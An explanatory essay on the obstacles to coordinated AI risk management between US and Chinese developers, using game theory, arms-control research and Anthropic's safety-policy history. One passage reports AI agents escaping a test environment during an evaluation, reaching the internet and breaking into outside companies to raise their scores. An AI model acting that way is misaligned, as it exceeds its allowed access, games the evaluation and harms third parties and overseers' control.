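# Why globally coordinated AI risk management is hard: mistrust between leading developers and the lack of compliance mechanisms

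## What coordinated AI risk management would require

Coordinated AI risk management means that several developers or states apply agreed safeguards, including limits on what they build or release. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI model, such as a test before release, a halt to training, or security for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model). Frontier developers, the companies or state projects at or near the highest level of capability, already apply some safeguards on their own. The argument for acting jointly is that any sufficiently capable model, whoever built it, could pose the gravest risks, including large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over an AI system.

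Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why acting alone may not be enough. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. If one developer removes its own risk entirely, the total falls to 10 percent. But the other may respond by taking the careful developer's customers, hurrying, and doubling its own risk to 20 percent, which makes the total slightly worse than before. Whether a lone safeguard helps therefore depends a good deal on how rivals respond. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, makes the same point about slowing down, which could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers simply catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that it cannot stop alone, but that interest does not affect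 the logic of the argument.

An attacker refused by one model can turn to another. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It was only a few months behind leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks that the testers set. Z.ai cannot recall copies already downloaded. Refusals in American models still give defenders time to fix weaknesses before a freely available model can exploit them. That delay lasts only months, and its length depends on the capability gap between developers.

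### The parties and the distance between them

The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta also in contention. For China, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Z.ai and Moonshot also belong on the list. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on a widely used index in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Coordination would also involve the American and Chinese governments.

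Taiwan also matters because it is home to TSMC, the dominant manufacturer of advanced chips, and Malaysia matters because it appears to be a route by which restricted chips reach China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

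The gap in capability is much narrower than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Other measures give a longer lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In cyber capabilities alone, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of six to seven months for a newer Chinese model in October.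 On Epoch AI's general index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen.

At the other end, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026). When scores rise quickly, a small difference in score and a lag of several months can both be true. A fair summary for late 2026 is a lag of three to eight months, depending on the model and the test. All of these figures compare public models, and the companies may have stronger private ones. An American leader could therefore lose its lead by pausing alone for half a year, and a Chinese follower that joined a freeze would have to accept staying behind.

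### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Academics and critics of the industry had long called for a slowdown. In 2026 people inside the companies began to do so too, partly because AI now does so much AI research. Anthropic reported that by May its models wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into its products and systems. On a standard exercise in making a small training program run faster, its best model achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still chose the research goals. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. If that happens, a lead of a few months could be worth far more than it is today, and negotiators would have less time.

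Scientific American quoted people who doubted the premise. The computer scientist Mark Riedl said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", and others expected AI to keep improving without a dramatic break.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on the evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI paused part of its model development. Within days, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support international tools for slowing development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote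 that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026).

### Agreement between companies and agreement between states

Companies could make a deal among themselves, or governments could make one for them. A deal among companies is probably quicker. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, asked for this because they thought AI was likely to move faster than governments could, but they did not offer it as a replacement for government action.

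But a deal between companies binds only those that sign, and a government can disrupt it. During the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of another (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The order to Anthropic covered access by all foreign nationals. A similar order would block the access to American models that Chinese testers might well need in a joint testing scheme. A government that can stop a release can presumably also press for one. If officials came to believe that China was pulling ahead, they would give little weight to a company's promise to a Chinese competitor, particularly when, by Axios' estimate, roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Chinese companies could also face pressure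 from their own government.

A deal between states has the opposite weakness, because governments can make law but lack the companies' knowledge. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out that regulators mostly lack the computing power and technical staff to examine frontier models, and so rely on what developers report or choose to show them. It contrasts the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. A government in this position could sign a treaty in good faith and be unable to tell whether its own companies were complying. A durable agreement would probably have to involve both governments and companies, with states giving legal force to limits that developers know how to apply.

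### Four obstacles and an example

A hypothetical agreement, called the declare-and-hold agreement here, helps distinguish the difficulties. One frontier developer in the United States and one in China agree to declare to each other any training run above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each also agrees to hold the resulting model, neither releasing it nor using it to build a successor, until it passes tests that both have accepted. At least four different problems could break this agreement, and solving one may do nothing to solve another, though people who expect such a deal to fail often just cite "mistrust".

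The developers may not want the same limit. Given how the world's chips are distributed, a high threshold would catch mostly American training runs, while a low one would catch both sides' runs and might lock in their current positions. They could also disagree about how much danger there is, and a developer that doubts AI self-improvement will see every week of holding back as a pure loss. Chatham House attributes both governments' difficulties partly to differing interests. The United States hosts the largest AI companies and has little reason to bind them by international agreement when it could regulate them at home if it chose. Goldstein suspects that China's interest in security safeguards is largely about blunting the American lead. These are interpretations of motive, and motives can change after a bad enough accident. But if these interpretations are right, the agreement would fail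 before anyone had a chance to cheat, and inspections could not prevent that.

Suppose instead that both developers want the limit. The American one finishes a large run, declares it, and waits ten weeks for the tests. By Raschka's measure, ten weeks is most of its lead. It will wait if it believes the Chinese developer would do the same, and the Chinese developer faces the same question about the American one. This is an assurance problem, in which each side would keep an agreement if it were confident that the other would. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is worse because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Confidence in the other side is enough to solve an assurance problem but not a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's own account has elements of both. The company expects that it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did, but it also calls the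 incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead.

Outsiders who expect a violation may still be unable to detect it. The Chinese developer could train its next model in a data centre that outsiders do not know about, or split one large run into several that each fall below the threshold. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because the country discloses so little. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. With that much uncertainty about how many chips China has, it would be hard to rule out an undeclared training run.

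Evidence can also come late. In September 2026, Epoch AI published Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Intelligence agencies may well have known sooner, but discovering a violation is useful only if the detection lag, the time between its start and its discovery, is short compared with a lead of three to eight months.

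The Chinese developer would have similar doubts about the American one, which might lie. A developer could also break the declare-and-hold agreement without knowing it, if a model it was supposed to be holding got out. In the July incident, according to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Inspection would help with these problems, but Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes.

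Finally, if the American developer has good evidence of an undeclared Chinese training run, it can publish the evidence and stop complying itself, but that would end the limit rather than enforce it. Washington has power over American companies, as it showed in the summer, and Beijing has power over Chinese ones, but neither can compel the other's companies. Most international institutions cannot force a powerful state or its companies to comply.

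Control over chip supply is the closest thing to an enforcement mechanism. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States, so cutting deliveries could hurt a Chinese violator. But the United States already restricts those deliveries, which leaves it less to threaten to cut, and smuggling weakens the remaining threat. China could not put similar pressure on an American violator, because its main chip designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The two developers would also need someone to decide whether a violation had taken place. Anthropic says a credible pause would have to specify an adjudicator, among other things, but the declare-and-hold agreement has none. If one developer said that a model had passed the tests and the other said that it had failed, nobody would have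 the authority to settle the dispute.

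## Formal models of racing, trust and cheating

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Under the declare-and-hold agreement, each of two developers can comply or secretly violate it, which gives four possible outcomes. Game theory helps separate the obstacles to the agreement because they correspond to different rankings of these outcomes. The table shows one developer's payoffs, or what each outcome is worth to it per period. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters most, though some of the calculations below also depend on the gaps between them.

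| Outcome for one party | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Party that prefers the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It violates while the other complies | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both comply (joint restraint) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both violate (open race) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| It complies while the other violates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Axios spoke of a prisoner's dilemma because slowing down together is safer but slowing down alone risks defeat. That reasoning fits an assurance game just as well. The two games differ in the first two rows of the table, which show the payoffs to a developer that is certain its rival will comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, it still gains by violating (5 rather than 3 for complying), while in an assurance game it does better by complying (4 rather than 3 for violating).

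### Repeated play and the detection lag

If the parties play the prisoner's dilemma only once, both violate and each gets 1 instead of 3. Repetition can change this. Suppose the parties face the same choice every month, and each threatens to abandon restraint permanently if it discovers a violation. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next period relative to the present one, and let k be the detection lag in periods.

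A party that always complies gets 3 in every period, for a total of 3/(1 − d). A violator gets 5 for the k periods before the other side notices and 1 in every period after that, for a total of 5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k/(1 − d). Multiply both totals by (1 − d), and compliance is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − d^k) + d^k, or d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Payoffs at the moment of discovery must count for at least half as much as payoffs today. The required discount factor d is 0.50 with a lag of one period, 0.71 with two, 0.79 with three and 0.94 with twelve. Even a patient government may have a low d, because d also reflects the chance that the arrangement survives to the next period. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance each month that the contest will end, perhaps because somebody reaches self-improving AI, has a monthly d of at most 0.9. It will comply only if cheating is discovered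 within six months.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon derives the same condition in general form, with continuous time instead of periods. The general form also shows why lopsided agreements are fragile. If joint restraint is worth 4 to one developer and 2 to the other, the second needs d^k ≥ 0.75. With d at 0.9, it will tolerate a lag of two months instead of six.

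### A violation that wins for good

The calculation assumes that the violator returns to an ordinary race once discovered. But a secret training run might produce a model that speeds up its owner's research so much that the rival never catches up. If the violator then gets 4 instead of 1 in every period after discovery, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − d^k) + 4d^k, or d^k ≥ 2, which is impossible because d is below 1. The same holds for any lasting payoff above 3. Patience now increases the total gain from violating, which is (2 − d^k)/(1 − d). For a lag of one period, this gain rises from 3 when d is 0.5 to 11 when d is 0.9. Fearon notes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state once can weaken its opponents permanently and so has little to fear from retaliation.

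An agreement can then hold only if cheating is detected before it creates a permanent lead. If a lead becomes permanent after three undetected periods, a detection lag of two still allows an agreement between parties with d of at least 0.71, but a lag of three rules one out however patient they are. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point in practical terms, arguing that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it notices a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

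Whether slow detection makes violating an agreement worthwhile depends on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips with built-in means of checking and limiting their use, sets the value of an intact agreement at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. The first violator's chance of winning is near one half if the other side finds out quickly, and higher if it does not. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a violation that is detected quickly is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, so complying is better. If slow detection raises the violator's chance of winning to 0.8, a violation is worth 1.44, so violating is better. But at a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, the same violation is worth only 0.96, and complying is better again. Enough fear of catastrophe can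 therefore make up for poor monitoring, at least when both sides share it.

### Confidence, and parties that do not want the deal

In the assurance game, let p be a party's estimate of the probability that the other will comply. Complying is worth 4p on average, and violating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The party complies if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. Two developers that each put the other's compliance at 60 percent will both violate, although both would prefer mutual compliance. Better information about the rival can raise p. Reducing the harm from betrayal also helps. If early detection raises the payoff of a party that complies alone from 0 to 1, the required confidence falls to one half.

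Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. In an example with the payoffs in the first column and d at 0.8, each party chooses either to comply until it discovers a violation or to violate from the start. If discovery takes one period, a party's total payoff over all periods is 15 if both comply, 9 if it alone violates, 5 if both violate and 4 if it alone complies. It should then comply if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 7 chance that the other will. If discovery takes three periods, violating alone is worth almost 14.8, complying alone is worth less than 2.6, and the required confidence rises to 91 percent. Because slower detection increases the trust the parties need, mistrust and weak detection are hard to treat as rival explanations.

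Neither trust nor detection helps with the party in the last column. It prefers an open race to joint restraint, so the threat to resume racing does not deter it, and the condition is again d^k ≥ 2. Its payoffs would have to change. Compensation worth 1.5 per period, perhaps in money or access to chips, would raise its payoff from joint restraint to 4.5 and restore the condition d^k ≥ 0.5. A change in its view of the danger could have the same effect.

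It is unclear which side would be reluctant. Daley expects it to be the leader, because monitoring weakens a lead that would otherwise last. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions under which it is the follower. In their model, two states choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Racing is faster but carries a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its system. The model's main variable is the harm from that loss of control relative to the value of a safe win.

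When two states are equally capable, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that both race if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. If one state leads, with an 88 percent chance of winning when both adopt the same policy, the leader pauses and the follower races past it when the ratio is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

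Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the cost as high, and that a mutual pause may be closer than people assume. Their evidence, mostly open letters, polls, summits and new institutes since 2023, is weaker than their mathematical argument. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also has no detection lag, because the states choose only once.

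### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an older model of how much safety developers would give up in a race without any agreement. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on cutting safety.

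Suppose two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2. If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 1/3 if each knows only its own capability, and 5/12 if both know everything. A team that knows how far ahead it is can give up exactly as much safety as it must to stay in front. Under full information, the leader's safety level is the size of its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so when e = 1 a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of disaster. A team that knows no capabilities cannot tell whether reducing safety would change who wins, and it would bear the extra risk in cases where it would have won anyway.

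Under the same formulas, the risk with full information is 0.42 for two teams. Adding a third team raises it to 0.53, while halving the enmity between the original two lowers it to 0.23. Although more information generally raises the risk, full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners counts for a lot.

This is awkward for the declare-and-hold agreement, because declaring a very large run reveals capability as well as compliance to the rival. If the agreement later collapsed, both sides would race knowing more about the gap between them. The model does not show that secrecy is safer overall, because it leaves out agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

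### Choosing the terms

The parties also have to decide which limit to enforce. Fearon models this as a first phase in which two states prefer different versions of a deal and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Only then do they start the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let r be the rate at which states discount the future, so that a low r means patience. When both versions are enforceable and the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

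(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference between the two versions and c₁ and c₂ are the states' costs of going without a deal. With x − y at 1, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the expected delay is one year. Halve the discount rate and it becomes two years. Halving it also doubles the detection lag that the parties can tolerate, since enforcement depends on r multiplied by the lag. Patience makes a deal easier to keep and slower to reach, because patient states gain more from better terms and lose less by waiting for them.

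The exact result depends on having only two possible deals. If compromises are also possible, states may settle immediately or still hold out, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no single answer. The basic point still roughly applies to AI. Governments would have reason to bargain hard over a training threshold that they expected to last for decades. If they expected it to be obsolete in two years, they should settle faster, but they would also lose less future cooperation by violating it.

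Hard bargaining can also look like a refusal to cooperate. Some historians conclude that American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any deal with Moscow. Fearon instead reads a 1955 memo by Secretary of State John Foster Dulles as showing that Dulles expected the Soviet economy to buckle first and wanted to wait for better terms. An AI power that rejects a proposed limit could likewise prefer a race to any deal, or it could be holding out for a better one.

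People who study negotiations can also underestimate how much enforcement matters. States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have little reason to bargain seriously over it, and may sign something vague for political effect. Serious talks will therefore tend to concern problems where enforcement looked feasible, and the negotiators will mostly argue about terms rather than enforcement.

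### Monitoring that reassures and exposes

Inspection could shorten a long detection lag, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state can secretly arm, and another can watch it, attack it or arm in response. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter secret arming, but not so much that the watching state would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the deal. Suppose deterrence requires a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, but the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 50 percent chance. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both states, even though both would be better off with a deal.

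Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether the two states were complying, they could always make a deal, even when successful cheating would be decisive. This is compatible with the earlier result about permanent leads, which depends on the violator getting a head start. Good enough inspectors see the violation as it begins, so the violator gets only the race it would have had without an agreement.

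The trade-off is less severe when the activity being limited is large, slow and distinctive, because inspection can be less intrusive than for small activities that resemble civilian work. It is also less severe when a state keeps its other secrets elsewhere. Daley places AI between missile silos and biotechnology. A big training cluster is a visible industrial site, but it may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who use records to check the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

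Better technology may not solve the problem, because tools for checking an agreement can also produce military intelligence, as Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the resulting uncertainty gives domestic opponents grounds to demand stricter checks, and those demands renew the fear of spying. The proposed solution is to separate proof of compliance from everything else in the data, but Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone can do this against a hostile state.

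Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The trade-off is therefore an important obstacle, but these cases do not establish what share of failed agreements it explains. The model also fits AI imperfectly in one respect. In the model, arming is purely an expense, so stopping saves money that can help pay for a deal. Frontier AI earns money and has many peaceful uses, so limiting it may leave less surplus to share.

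### What players did in simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. Most games had 8 to 12 participants.

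Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to violate the agreement. No team in any game delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

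The results warrant caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count of agreements, violations or attacks. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they filled in the standard record form for only 17 games. Players also cannot punish violations after the last turn, so d is effectively zero on that turn and a prisoner's dilemma predicts violations. Real governments would still have to deal with each other afterwards, unless one of them had won so completely that this no longer mattered. The games are most useful for illustrating how people behave when they believe a race has a finish line.

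### Policy views and the payoffs behind them

People who favour verified limits assume that both sides would be better off with joint restraint than with an open race, and that monitoring can keep the detection lag short enough. Their case is strongest if the situation is already an assurance game. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both assumptions in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that militaries want the hazardous capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective because each side would fear the other's secret work. Their objection to unverified promises is convincing, but their claim about militaries is less so, because a government can want a dangerous capability and still prefer that nobody has it.

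Advocates of competing to stay ahead assume either that their country prefers the race or that no agreement could survive a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's plans to build it and to invest more than $53 billion. It said a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues recount. This argument concerns the 0 in the bottom row of the table. It is a strong argument against pausing alone but has little bearing on a joint, verified pause.

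*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, and concludes that competition drives work on alignment down to a bare minimum. Under this formula, a country that slows down alone becomes less secure. But if both countries have the same capability m, each has security (1 − ψ)m. When ψ is below 1, slowing down together also makes both less secure, so they would prefer to race. The formula becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1 or if one adds a term for the harm a disaster would do to both countries. Much of the disagreement over racing is about whether that harm should be counted and how large it is.

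The other crux is the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue for cooperation and deterrence instead of a race, and question whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, whose paper Dung co-wrote, a smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If losing safely is worth 0.3 of a win instead of nothing, the harm from catastrophe needed for two equal states to sustain a pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. In the simulations, more than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Chinese developers have recently tended to catch up within months, which also suggests that leads do not last, but self-improving AI could change that. Someone who expects it to has a coherent reason to think the prize is enormous.

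*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes a third approach and models a leading state that tries to reassure its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. If it succeeds, the rival has less reason to attack before the leader gains that advantage. In terms of the table, the leader is trying to raise the payoff of being behind. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising similarly now regard guarantees of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical.

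The leader makes its promise before it has the power to break it. Fearon describes the inability to promise credibly not to exploit future strength as a commitment problem. An ambitious leader would give the same assurances as a restrained one, so a useful signal would have to be one that a state planning to dominate would lose too much by sending. It is hard to think of many such signals that would still bind that state after a decisive breakthrough. Coe and Vaynman would start with monitoring instead, since the parties do not need to trust each other's intentions if monitoring is sufficient.

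### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who led the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper, propose making it impossible for any state to win the AI race alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to AI dominance, or close to losing control of its AI, would disable the rival's project. It could begin with espionage and covert tampering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and in the extreme case to missiles or wider hostilities. Because each state expects this response, neither tries to win alone.

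The proposal directly addresses the problem that later retaliation could not deter a state from seeking a permanent lead. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops a violator in time and leaves it in an ordinary race worth 1 per period. If sabotage fails, the violator gets 5 in every period from then on. Violating is then worth 5 − 4q per period on average, so compliance is at least as good when q is one half or more. This holds regardless of how much a state values future payoffs. But a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found, so q depends heavily on early detection.

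The threat also has to be believable. Suppose that, for the threatened state, a successful attack that restores an open race is worth 1, a resulting war is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of war is below 1 in 11. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that leaders would carry out an attack such as destroying data centres, and notes that sabotage has typically happened in wartime. It adds that deterrence needs clear red lines that states can monitor, and that governments may be too slow to develop the means of sabotage. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for a rival state to get in.

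Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take deterrence seriously but expect it to slow progress, not stop it permanently. They also warn that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain inspections. These additions bring the proposal much closer to verified limits than its name suggests. It then faces the same problem of access, because information that shows inspectors a data centre is harmless may also show them how to disable it.

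### Payoffs that nobody can observe

We can't determine from these models which column of the table a government or company belongs in. Fearon complained in 1998 that most of the work in such analyses went into arguing for one set of preferences or another, and the AI literature has the same weakness. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American administration facing an election every four years may act against the country's long-term interest, and a company's board, investors and researchers may all have different payoffs.

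A developer's behaviour only partly reveals its preferences. If the American developer in the example released a model before the tests were complete, it might have wanted the advantage all along or feared that its Chinese rival was about to do the same. Its response to a proposed conditional commitment, a promise to apply a safeguard only if rivals verifiably do the same, would reveal more. A developer in an assurance game should accept the inspections needed to make such a promise work, including inspections of itself. One in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to want its rival inspected more closely than itself, while a developer that prefers the race should object to any terms, however good the verification.

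## How developers have acted on their safety promises

A developer deciding whether to trust a rival can look at how the rival acted on its earlier promises. Most of these promises covered a company's own models, so this record is an imperfect guide to how the company would behave under a joint limit. But it gives some idea of how much a company will give up to keep a promise before it changes the terms.

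### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards for models above a certain capability. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were. The company hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and that governments would eventually write something like them into law.

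Part of this plan worked. Anthropic (2026) noted in February that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help making chemical or biological weapons. To comply, it had to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it judged the cost reasonable.

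The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company also kept adjusting the requirements. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time for thorough testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but a suspicious rival would still notice that the ASL-3 security requirement became easier to meet just as it took effect.

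Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and a central log of all critical development work. Under the much more demanding industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it.

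Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND says that SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

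A collective action problem underlies these reasons: stopping alone may not make the world safer if rivals carry on. Anthropic adds that a careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is sound up to a point, but Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

Critics took this as a reason to trust such promises less. The AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also mentioned the deleted pledge when it covered the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused AI companies of recklessly rushing towards self-improving systems. GovAI, a research institute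 on AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice, though it worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it does little to build trust, because a rival wants to know what Anthropic will do when a safeguard becomes burdensome. Anthropic kept the easier commitments and rewrote the burdensome ones in advance. A rival can't tell from this whether Anthropic was honest and had learned something, or never meant to keep the burdensome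 commitments.

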